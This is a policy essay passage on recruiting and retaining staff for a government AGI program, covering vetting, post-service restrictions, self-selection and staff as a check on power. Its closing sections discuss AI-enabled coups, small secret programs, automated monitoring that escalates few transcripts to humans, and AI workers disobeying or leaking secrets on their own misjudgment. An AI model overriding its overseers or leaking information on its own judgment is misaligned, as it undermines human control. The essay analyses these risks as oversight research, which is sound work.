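Wartime vetting at Los Alamos, by contrast, was too lax. Klaus Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party in 1932, fled the Nazis in 1933 and become a British physicist. British security knew of reports that he was a communist but cleared him, and the Americans accepted Britain's word. He passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union until well after the war and confessed in January 1950. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest physicist, also gave away the design of the plutonium bomb and never faced trial. The stolen information sped up the Soviet bomb program by one to several years.

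A rule excluding anyone with a communist past would have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have removed Oppenheimer's brother Frank, a physicist on the project, and quite possibly Oppenheimer himself. The Army's security officers watched Oppenheimer closely while Fuchs and Hall went unnoticed, so more suspicion did not lead to better detection. Still, the danger of espionage was real, and an AGI program would face a more capable foreign intelligence service. Candidates who want the program to protect its work have to accept being investigated.

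The argument for political control is that voters elect presidents to run the government, and a president who could not replace agency heads would have little power to carry out the policies people voted for. Technical staff also have their own opinions and interests. Safety-minded researchers should find some of this persuasive, since they would want a president to be able to remove a program director who ignored danger. But a president could use the same power to remove a director who warned of danger. Elected officials can legitimately decide whether the program goes ahead, what it builds and how much it spends, but not what its tests found. A government that punishes advice or alters results will end up knowing less about its own program.

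### What would reduce the deterrent

Protections for staff who make legal mistakes would be the easiest to offer. The scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey who avoided federal grants mostly feared the consequences of an error on a form. A program could let staff correct an honest omission without penalty and publish examples of what it counts as a disqualifying foreign tie. It could also bar officials from using a researcher's technical advice as grounds for withdrawing a clearance. That rule would have excluded the hydrogen bomb charge against Oppenheimer, but the commission found other grounds for denying him clearance, so the rule would not help much without a fair appeal.

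Clearance appeals are currently weak. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' complaints cannot review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Agencies run their own appeals. The Energy Department offers its employees and its contractors' staff a hearing before an administrative judge who also works for the department. Congress could give a panel outside the executive branch the final decision on clearances in an AGI program, with cleared lawyers for the researcher and a deadline of a few months. The researcher could do unclassified work on full pay until the panel ruled. However, such a panel would sometimes restore access to someone whom security officers rightly suspected.

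A director's fixed term may be hard to enforce, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to stop a president from dismissing the heads of agencies. For ordinary staff, a program could instead promise full salary if it dismissed them without cause. The young researcher in the invented example would receive $750,000 for three years at $250,000, which is far less than the $20 million in lost future earnings but enough to cover a job search. The promise would also give officials a reason to check a candidate's past employers before making an offer.

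Working for a contractor is probably the best protection against political interference. Contractors' staff do not normally have to answer federal hiring questions, they do not become probationary when the administration changes, and their university or company can keep them on after a minister or secretary loses confidence in them. But contractor employment does little against a loyalty investigation. The Army ended Qian's research by revoking his security clearance, even though he worked for Caltech.

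## Restrictions on careers after government service

Few recruits would expect to stay in a state program for the rest of their careers, and many would want to return to a frontier lab. The joining condition counts the pay they lose during service but assumes a lab would rehire them immediately at the same pay. Laws on former officials would restrict some of what they could do next, and secrecy would restrict more.

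### What the law restricts

The main American law on former federal employees, section 207 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, limits their contacts with the government on someone else's behalf. It does not bar them from working for any particular employer, as the government's ethics office explains in *18 U.S.C. § 207*. Under this law, someone could leave a government AGI lab and immediately start working at OpenAI.

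| Source | What a former staff member may not do | For how long | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 207(a)(1) | Try to influence the government, for someone else, on a specific contract or case he or she worked on | Permanently | Federal employees of any rank |
| 18 U.S.C. 207(a)(2) | The same, for contracts and cases that were under his or her responsibility in the last year of service | 2 years | Mainly managers |
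| 18 U.S.C. 207(c) | Ask the old agency for official action on someone else's behalf | 1 year | Senior staff, mostly defined by pay |
| 18 U.S.C. 207(d) | The same, and also lobby top officials in other agencies | 2 years | Cabinet secretaries and a few others |
| 50 U.S.C. 3073a | Do security-related work for a foreign government | 30 months, or permanently for six countries | Staff and contractors in designated intelligence posts |
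| Classified information agreement | Reveal classified information | For life | Everyone with a clearance |
| UK business appointment rules | Take some outside jobs without approval | Up to 2 years | Mainly senior civil servants |

Section 207 mostly affects lobbyists and senior officials. The one-year ban covers staff whose basic pay is at least 86.5 percent of Level II on the pay scale for top officials. Level II is $228,000 in the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), so the threshold is $197,220. A researcher at the top of the General Schedule earns $20 less.

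A program that paid more to attract researchers would push them over the threshold. Under the Office of Personnel Management's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), an agency can by default pay people in critical posts up to Level I ($253,100). A researcher paid $250,000, as in the invented example, would then probably count as senior. One paid exactly the Level I rate might, on a literal reading, face the two-year ban that applies to cabinet secretaries.

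Even these researchers could join a lab. The law also lets former staff give the government purely scientific or technological information, under procedures the agency accepts. They could therefore explain a technical result to their old colleagues while someone else at the lab argued for the contract. The ethics office can waive the one-year ban for posts that an agency would otherwise struggle to fill.

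Employers may interpret the law more strictly than its text requires. The Institute for Law & AI cites advice from MIT's lawyers that staff who work substantially on a matter for the government cannot work on the same matter when they return to the university. The statute only forbids them from trying to influence the government on that matter. A cautious lab might keep a former government researcher away from any project connected with the program. Staff of a contractor-run lab would mostly avoid this problem, because the conflict-of-interest rules generally do not apply to contractors.

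Section 3073a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code is more likely to affect a technical researcher's choice of job. It covers posts that the head of an intelligence agency designates because they give access to exceptionally sensitive information. For 30 months after leaving such a post, a person may not do work related to security, intelligence or the military for any foreign government, or for a company that a foreign government controls or mainly funds. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, and breaking it can mean up to five years in prison. Former staff must also report such foreign work when they accept it and every year afterwards, and the law sets no end date for the reporting.

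Whether this law covered AGI researchers would depend on which part of the government ran the program. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* applies it to the department's intelligence office. Researchers elsewhere in the department would probably not be covered unless Congress extended the law. If it did apply, a researcher would need a waiver to go straight to national security work at Britain's AI Security Institute, even though Britain is an ally. Agency heads can grant waivers for up to five years at a time and can revoke them with 60 days' notice. The law would most affect researchers who hoped to return to a country where the state funds most advanced AI work.

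The rule has also become much stricter. In 2015 it only required people with access to the most sensitive intelligence to report foreign government jobs for up to two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. Congress added the 30-month ban in March 2022 and the permanent ban that December. A recruit therefore can't assume that the restrictions in force when they join will be the same when they leave.

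In Britain, the AI Security Institute's staff are civil servants. Senior civil servants need approval for outside jobs they take within two years of leaving. More junior staff normally need it for only one year, and only in particular circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer. Their department can delay the move or restrict what they work on. Someone who had tested one lab's unreleased models and wanted to join its competitor would probably need to apply for approval. The rules are not a statute, and the government has few ways to punish people who ignore them, whereas breaches of the Official Secrets Act, which covers disclosure, can lead to prison.

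### Costs the law does not mention

A recruit who spends three years on secret work leaves with a three-year gap in their publication record. This matters most to young researchers who want a university post, because hiring committees judge them largely on recent papers. It would matter less to someone returning to a frontier lab, because the people they compete with have also published less in recent years.

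The gap is worse if the researcher cannot describe the work. A new employer may learn only a job title, some dates and an officially approved summary. Former CIA officers must submit even their résumés for review. Referees inside the program face the same limits, so they can say that a colleague was excellent but not what the colleague did.

Secrecy also covers methods. If a researcher learns in the program that a popular way of training models fails at large scale, it could be a crime to warn a later employer that is about to spend $100 million trying it. Even if another country's researchers publish the same finding, it usually stays classified until an American official declassifies it, so the researcher still can't confirm it. Employees who leave a frontier lab also have to protect its trade secrets, but companies usually enforce that duty through lawsuits rather than prosecution.

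AI research skills go out of date quickly. If the state program is at the frontier, its staff may leave with better skills than they brought. If it is a year behind, they will return to tools and methods that their former colleagues already know well. They will not catch up by reading papers while the labs keep their most valuable methods unpublished.

Employers would probably offset these costs by offering lower salaries. If a lab paid a returning researcher $1.8 million a year instead of $2 million, the researcher would lose $2 million over ten years, as much as in a year without pay.

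### The price of a waiting year

No American law makes a researcher wait before joining a private lab, but a state program might want to require a waiting period so that the secrets its staff know are out of date before a competitor can use them. In the invented example, a researcher who earns $250,000 a year instead of $2 million for three years gives up $5.25 million. An unpaid year of waiting afterwards would add another $2 million, or 38 percent.

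The table shows how paid leave changes this. The fourth column gives the V that a researcher with $0.5 million saved would need to join, based on their money at the end of the fourth year. Without a waiting year, this is 0.96, lower than the 1.65 for service alone, because the researcher earns lab pay again in the fourth year. The last column assumes 400 staff on three-year terms, so about 133 leave each year.

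| Pay during the waiting year | Pay lost over four years | Increase | V needed to join | Yearly cost to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting year | $5.25 million | | 0.96 | |
| $2 million | $5.25 million | 0% | 0.96 | $267 million |
| $1 million | $6.25 million | 19% | 1.33 | $133 million |
| $250,000 | $7 million | 33% | 1.73 | $33 million |
| Nothing | $7.25 million | 38% | 1.92 | |

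An unpaid year increases the money this researcher loses by 38 percent but doubles the V he or she needs, because it comes after three years on low pay, when little money is left. For a researcher with $20 million saved, the required V rises only from 0.21 to 0.30.

Paying researchers their program salary during the waiting year barely helps. Paying them what a lab would removes the financial loss, but it would cost the program more than two and a half times its yearly salary bill of $100 million, and the researchers would still lose a year of experience. The wait is no loss to researchers who plan to retire or move to a university, provided the program bars only work at competing labs.

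An unpaid waiting year raises the loss in pay proportionally much more for people who leave early. Someone who left after two months would lose about $0.3 million without a waiting year and $2.3 million with an unpaid one. To encourage people to try the job, a program could make the wait proportional to the time they had served.

### Non-compete clauses at frontier labs

Some AI researchers already face waiting periods at private companies. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-compete clauses to stop staff in Britain from joining rivals for months after they left. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, the clauses particularly affected people working on key projects such as Gemini, and some senior researchers had to take a year of paid "garden leave", during which they could not take another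 job. One former employee thought no company would want to sign someone who could not start for a year, which is "forever in AI".

British courts enforce non-compete clauses if they are no wider than the employer reasonably needs, while California law voids almost all of them. A federal program based in California would probably need an act of Congress to impose a waiting period, since a clause in an ordinary employment contract might be unenforceable there.

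DeepMind has since found it harder to attract and keep staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. DeepMind's share of these companies' hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Worldwide, the number of people DeepMind hired for each one who left fell from about twelve to two.

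This is what one would expect if waiting periods put off applicants, but the figures are very weak evidence that they did. Current and former staff blamed better offers elsewhere, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and Zeki pointed to the tighter publication rules. None of them mentioned non-competes. Rivals were also expanding in Europe, which would have cut DeepMind's share even if its terms had stayed the same. The figures do suggest that non-competes are not enough to keep people, since a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic.

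### China's travel limits

China restricts some AI researchers' travel abroad while they are still in their jobs. It has long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies in this way. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that it had extended the practice to private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Selected founders, researchers and executives now need official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. Previously, some AI engineers had to report trips but did not always need permission.

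The limits grew on 15 September, when new rules took effect that allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). By the end of the month, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reports. These accounts of who needs approval rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list.

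Bloomberg expects the limits to make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep staff, and to push ambitious engineers to go abroad early, before officials consider them important. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that Chinese researchers abroad may hesitate to return. It is too soon for data on these predictions.

The Chinese limits would deter people from joining a state AGI program less than similar American ones would. A Chinese researcher at a private lab may already need permission to travel, so joining the state program would change little. An American at a private lab can normally travel and change jobs freely, and so would give up much more by joining a restrictive program. The American government could remove that difference by restricting the private labs too, but it would then risk driving researchers abroad.

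### Reasons to restrict departures

A program with dangerous secrets has good reason to care where its staff work after they leave. In 2019 Reuters revealed that former American intelligence staff had helped the United Arab Emirates hack the phones and computers of activists, journalists and rival governments. Three of them agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. Congress passed the 30-month ban about six months later. According to the guidance on the law, described in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*, some foreign jobs serve American interests but others may threaten national security.

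Secrecy duties alone may not protect an AGI program because they are hard to enforce. If one expert can explain an important algorithm to another in ten minutes, investigators would struggle to prove that a former employee had passed it on. A rival lab could also benefit without anyone deliberately breaking the law, since a researcher who knows which approach works may unintentionally steer a team toward it. A one-year waiting period reduces both risks because secrets lose value as the field advances, but the researcher's skills go out of date for the same reason.

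Restrictions might also improve life inside the program. If leaders did not expect their staff to leave soon for a competitor, they could tell more of them about the whole project, as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos. Some recruits might accept tighter limits on their later careers in return for knowing more about the project.

Service can also make a researcher more valuable to later employers. If the program trained the largest models in the country, its staff would have experience that few others could offer. A security clearance also helps, because companies that do classified work need cleared staff. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a former holder needs a new clearance only after more than 24 months without access. A researcher would recover the $5.25 million lost during service over ten years if later employers paid 26 percent more than they otherwise would, or 36 percent more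 with an unpaid waiting year.

Many physicists left Los Alamos with better reputations than they had when they arrived, and universities competed to hire them. Employers knew what these physicists had helped to do because the government published an official account of the project within a week of Hiroshima. A state AGI program might stay secret for decades, and staff who left it would then have to persuade employers of their value without such an account.

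### Why tighter exit rules can shrink a program

The effect of exit rules on the size of a program depends on how they change both departures and applications. If the number of staff is steady,

staff = people who join each year / share of staff who leave each year

Suppose a quarter of a program's staff leave each year and 100 people join, which keeps it at 400 staff. A strict exit rule then cuts the share who leave to 15 percent. If 80 people a year still join, the program eventually grows to about 530. If only 50 join, it shrinks to about 330. It stays at 400 if 60 join, so a rule that cuts the leaving rate by 40 percent enlarges the program only if it cuts recruitment by less than 40 percent.

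Recruitment could easily fall by more than departures, because staff must either stay or accept the waiting year, while candidates can avoid it by never joining. Candidates for a secret program also know little about the job, which makes the freedom to leave especially valuable to them. People with the best outside offers would lose the most from the waiting year, so the strongest candidates would be the most likely to stay away. Leaders might not notice the problem at first, because departures would fall at once, while people who accepted before the rule changed would keep arriving from the clearance process for months.

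The best evidence on exit rules comes from Michigan, which began enforcing non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there then changed employers about 8 percent less often than inventors in states that still did not enforce such clauses. Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh later found that enforcement also drove inventors, especially those with the most influential work, to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce the clauses. Both studies followed people who were already inventors, so they do not measure how many candidates turned down jobs because of the clauses. Most of these inventors also earned far less than AI researchers do, and people with a few million dollars at stake might respond more strongly.

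The program could make joining less risky while losing little protection. It could apply the waiting period only to staff who know its central secrets, and fix the rules for each recruit on the day they join. Congress did something similar when it made the foreign-work ban permanent in 2022. It required agencies to give existing intelligence staff 30 to 60 days after written notice to opt out of a designated post before the ban applied to them. Agencies may also give staff a written opinion on whether a particular foreign job would break the law. An AGI program could offer similar opinions to anyone considering a job at a lab. It could also agree with each recruit, before they start, on an unclassified description of the work to show later employers.

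## Who joins, and how that shapes the program

An unpaid waiting year would deter candidates with the best outside offers more than the rest, so it would change who joins a program as well as how many. Other draws and deterrents do the same. Economists call this self-selection, and its effects can add up, because people who dislike a job are less likely to apply and more likely to leave if hired.

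### A thousand researchers

Suppose 1,000 researchers could do a program's work, and 380 of them are positive about state work, 380 are neutral and 240 are negative. These proportions match CSET's 2020 survey of how AI workers felt about Pentagon projects. If researchers join at invented rates of 10 percent for the positive group, 4 percent for the neutral and 1 percent for the negative, the program gets about 56 people. Of these, 68 percent are positive, compared with 38 percent of the original 1,000.

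The table shows how three changes would affect these numbers.

| Change | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Total | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 55.6 | 68% |
| A deterrent halves the neutral and negative rates | 38.0 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 46.8 | 81% |
| Lower pay cuts every rate by 16 percent | 32.0 | 12.8 | 2.0 | 46.8 | 68% |
| A deterrent halves the positive rate | 19.0 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 36.6 | 52% |

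A deterrent such as military command might halve the rates at which researchers who are neutral or negative about state work join the program. The program would then lose only 16 percent of its recruits, but the share who already favored state work would rise to 81 percent. The number who did not already favor it would fall from about 18 to 9. If managers formed teams of five at random, the chance that everyone on a team already favored state work would rise from 15 to 35 percent. Lower pay could reduce recruitment by the same amount without changing the mix, so leaders who looked only at headcount could not tell the two deterrents apart.

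Some deterrents would make the staff's views more mixed. In CSET's survey, respondents with positive views more often named clearances and poor resources as drawbacks. If slow clearances halved the rate at which positive people joined and affected no one else, the program would lose a third of its recruits, and barely half of the rest would be positive. Fixing the clearance process would then bring in more people and make the staff's views more alike.

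### Two recruitment experiments

Employers rarely change one feature of a job while keeping everything else the same, so it is hard to tell from ordinary hiring how pay or advertising affects who applies. Economists have run experiments that deliberately varied one feature of government jobs in Mexico and Zambia.

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted 350 agents to find out what public services people lacked in poor and often violent municipalities. According to Dal Bó and Finan (2018), in *Institutions, State Capabilities, and Development*, officials worried that low pay would attract bad candidates and that high pay would attract people who cared only about money. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi therefore had recruiters offer 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting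 Public Sector Employees* summarizes the results.

The sites with higher pay attracted more able applicants, who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations, on an index of public service motivation. Higher pay also made people more likely to accept a job offer. Dal Bó and Finan report acceptance rates of 55 percent with higher pay and 42 percent with lower pay, a gain of 13 percentage points, while J-PAL puts the gain at 15.

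Higher pay also made people more willing to accept bad locations. Among those offered the lower wage, acceptance fell by 2.7 percentage points for each extra ten kilometers from home, but distance made almost no difference among those offered the higher wage. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi 2012) estimates that a 1 percent rise in pay increases the supply of workers by about 2 percent. The experiment didn't test whether the more able applicants did better work.

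*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) measured the job performance of people recruited with different messages. In 2010, Zambia's health ministry recruited community health workers, who visit households in remote areas. In half of 48 districts, the recruitment posters read "Want to serve your community?" In the other half, they stressed the chance to become a nurse or doctor. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in their work should come mainly from who had applied.

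The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants seemed less public-spirited on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and it disappeared among the ablest applicants. The selection panels mostly chose from that group, so their hires were equally public-spirited in both halves of the country. Health workers recruited through the career posters made 29 percent more household visits over 18 months, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower in their areas.

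Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which able people have better alternatives, so those who apply for a modest government job must care a lot about the work. Career prospects attract more of these people, along with some less able applicants who care less, but a good panel can turn the latter down.

The Mexican and Zambian results may differ less than they seem to. The Mexican experiment changed the wage, while the Zambian one replaced an appeal to service with an appeal to ambition. They also measured public spirit differently. The Mexican index covered compassion, social justice and interest in policymaking. The Zambian one counted whether applicants expected to stay in their community, so someone who wanted to train as a doctor elsewhere would score lower however much they cared about patients. But higher pay can deter public-spirited people from some jobs. Ashraf and colleagues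 cite a 2019 study by Erika Deserranno in which expecting higher earnings discouraged such people from applying to a charity whose workers sold goods as well as promoting health.

The applicants in these experiments were very different from AI researchers. Most of the Zambian applicants were farmers, and the Mexican applicants' previous pay averaged 4,276 pesos, which was between the two wages offered, whereas a state AGI program might offer an eighth of lab pay. The experiments suggest that the program could pay more without losing its most committed candidates, at least if it chose carefully among applicants. They are weaker evidence that a modest raise would attract many people who now earn millions.

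Ashraf and colleagues' model fits the AGI case. A top researcher who gives up $2 million a year for $250,000 must care strongly about something in the job, but it need not be the public good. It could be beating China, having power over the technology or preventing a disaster. The Zambian posters changed who applied without changing the job, so a program that advertised itself as a race would probably attract people who wanted to win one. Interviews might not correct this, because in Zambia the traits that best predicted performance explained only 44 percent of the gap between the two groups of workers. The rest came from unmeasured differences.

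### Weapons designers at Livermore

If a program's staff share a belief, they may have held it when they applied or learned it at work. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had protested against nuclear weapons, studied both possibilities at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory around the end of the Cold War. In his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, he says he wanted to know why a new graduate would choose to spend a life designing weapons that could kill millions of people.

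Three quarters of the weapons scientists in his book *Nuclear Rites* were active Christians, and an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and the policies of Presidents Reagan and Bush, according to MIT News. They did not fear the weapons they made. Many thought the bombs deterred war so well that nobody would ever use them, and so saw their work as different from making conventional weapons such as napalm, according to a review of the book in MIT Technology Review.

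Gusterson thought weapons designers learned much of this confidence at the laboratory. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament, quotes his argument that the laboratory shapes its employees' fears, joys and excitements as well as their beliefs. With each successful nuclear test, the designers solved a hard technical problem, which strengthened their belief that competent people could control the weapons. Yee's (1998) review of the book mentions another part of this process, the investigation for a nuclear clearance, which Gusterson treats as a rite of passage.

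The group also quotes Donald King, an administrator who left the laboratory and joined the antinuclear movement. He had the impression that most employees took the job because they needed work and the pay was good. If he was right, most people did not arrive with firm views about deterrence. But King had turned against the laboratory, which may have inclined him to think his former colleagues had no strong reasons for being there.

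The mix of political views at Livermore also suggests that staff learned to believe in deterrence at the lab, but doesn't prove it. A liberal who opposed the Vietnam War could already have believed in deterrence, and graduates who rejected it probably never applied. Gusterson studied people who had joined and stayed, so he could not tell how many others the work had put off.

The Zambian experiment shows how to separate the two explanations by questioning the same recruits when they arrive and again later. Ashraf and colleagues gave each health worker 50 beans to divide among cards naming possible benefits of the job. On arrival, those recruited through the career posters put 38 percent more weight on career prospects than the others did. After training, the difference had gone, because the others now cared more about careers and less about serving the community. Opinions about a job's benefits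 probably change more easily than moral beliefs do. An AGI program could ask recruits about the danger of AI and the threat from China, both on arrival and later, and have outsiders check whether their answers converged.

If beliefs are mostly learned, recruiting skeptics would help less than it seems to, because some would stop being skeptics. Researchers who joined to keep an eye on the program would have reason to write down their views beforehand, so they could later tell whether new evidence or new colleagues had changed their minds.

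### What a program of believers would do differently

Self-selection would probably lead staff to overestimate the foreign threat, even if nobody misled them. Suppose five researchers put the chance that China is close to AGI at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and the right figure is 30 percent. Their average is correct, but if only the two with the highest estimates join, the average inside the program is 45 percent. Self-selection would probably also lead staff to underestimate AI's danger, because people who think the danger is small have less reason to avoid a program that hurries. Leaders who polled their own staff on either question would get a biased answer and might mistake the staff's agreement for evidence.

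The staff would probably also accept different risks than people at the labs would. Those who expect disaster if China wins will tolerate a riskier training run, since they compare it with defeat rather than with waiting. In other ways the staff might be more cautious. Someone willing to accept vetting, monitoring and rules about foreign friends is likely to be careful with secrets, and may also hesitate to break a rule to warn the public.

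A program with few skeptics would probably have less dissent. Many people who notice a problem say nothing until someone else speaks, so a team with one skeptic may behave quite differently from a team with none. Compartmentalization would make this worse, because those skeptics might work in groups that never see the dangerous part of the project.

Safety-minded researchers would also be scarce if the program's leaders seemed unlikely to stop when warned, because the researchers most likely to ask them to stop would stay away or leave.

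Small accidents could also make a large difference to how many safety-minded researchers join. Suppose ten are considering a program. One would join alone, another would join if one colleague had, another if two had, and so on up to the person who wants nine colleagues. All ten would join. But if the person who wanted one colleague takes a different job, only the researcher willing to come alone joins, because everyone else wants at least two colleagues. A program that wanted safety researchers would do better to make offers to a group than to approach them one at a time.

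### Whether this is a problem

A government might prefer to hire people who believe in the program, because people who share a goal can trust one another with more information and are less likely to leak it or quit at a critical moment. The danger of espionage makes this a serious argument. But enthusiasm for a project is a poor test of loyalty to the country that runs it, as Klaus Fuchs showed when he passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

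Believers can also become critics, as Szilárd and Rotblat did. People who care about a mission have a reason to object when leaders abandon it, and leaders may find them harder to dismiss than someone who disliked the project from the beginning. But believers are more likely to object that leaders have abandoned the mission than to ask whether the mission was right.

Frontier labs select their staff too. Many safety employees left OpenAI in 2024, uneasy that the company might overlook future dangers, according to TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Each such departure leaves a lab's remaining staff a little more comfortable with its work.

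Labs also filter who joins them, so it would be unfair to compare a state program with an ideal lab full of independent critics. But the labs do not all select the same people. By Andrew Trask's count, the share of staff who signed the July letter on pacing AI was about five times as high at Anthropic as at Google DeepMind. Someone who leaves a lab can also join another one, or criticize the industry in public as Coxon did. If a single program replaced the labs, the country would have one filter instead of several, and secrecy would keep most people who left from explaining why.

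### Needing fewer recruits

AI may soon reduce the number of people a program has to attract. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close human direction. It did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

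To produce these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff did each kind of task, and had a separate Claude model assign the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company published the method, but rating tasks doesn't show how many hours of human work the AI saves.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shares apply to working time and that supervising a task takes a fifth as long as doing it. A program that would otherwise need 400 researchers would need about 317 if AI led 26 percent of the work, and 112 if it led 90 percent. A salary budget of $100 million, which pays 400 people $250,000 each, would pay 112 people almost $900,000 each. Automation could therefore shrink the pay gap as well as the number of posts. But a program in a race might prefer to keep all 400 people and do more research.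 If it did cut posts, the remaining ones would probably require senior people who can judge an AI's work, and they are the hardest to recruit.

A smaller program could also be more uniform. In the group of 1,000 researchers, 56 would join, and 38 of those are positive about state work. If automation cut the program's needs by a third, it could fill every post with people like those 38 and would not need to make the job acceptable to anyone else. It would have much less reason to meet demands like those the physicists made of Oppenheimer in 1943.

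### Staff as a check on power

Leaders of governments and armies, even dictators, depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one person. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how labs use their own models internally, warns that a small group with very advanced AI might manage without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower version of the danger. Governments have to avoid antagonizing their own police and soldiers too much, and automation would remove that limit.

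Staff often provide only a weak check. Few people resigned over military contracts in 2026, and most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos when he left. But leaders may avoid giving an order because they expect staff to refuse it, and that effect wouldn't show up in the number of resignations. A single refusal can also matter. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm without being certain that it was. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow that kind of human disobedience.

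Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that AI lets a lab do secret research with fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Google's Maven needed. He expects that only a few dozen people in a secret AGI program would be responsible for checking whether the most advanced systems were safe, and that a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks the White House would see a whistleblower as a traitor if the president already supported the project.

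Fewer staff would also make it harder for other countries to check what a program was doing, because fewer people could disclose a treaty violation. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), some people would probably remain even if AI did all the engineering, including managers, overseers and the workers who build and maintain data centers. But an electrician at a data center is unlikely to know what a training run is for.

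People at Anthropic already see only a small part of what its AI does. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. Software checks every action and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which only about 50 reach a person.

The AI workers could provide some of the missing check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. Forethought recommends that AI research systems refuse to build hidden loyalties into other models, and that independent teams test whether they do. These protections could be stronger than human conscience, because an AI has no career or family for a manager to threaten. But the people who train the systems could remove the protections, and an AI that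 misjudged a situation might leak secrets.

Somebody in the program would have to set rules for when its AI workers should disobey. If 112 people worked there and 81 percent had arrived in favor of state work, only about 21 would have come with other views, and compartmentalization might keep those 21 from seeing the rules. Kokotajlo proposes that labs publish their safety arguments and give at least ten thousand external researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He accepts that rivals would learn something from this, but thinks China's government would probably find out most of it anyway. A secret state program would be very unlikely to admit ten thousand outsiders. It could more easily give security clearances to a few dozen critics who had refused to work for it, and let them read the rules and test the models.
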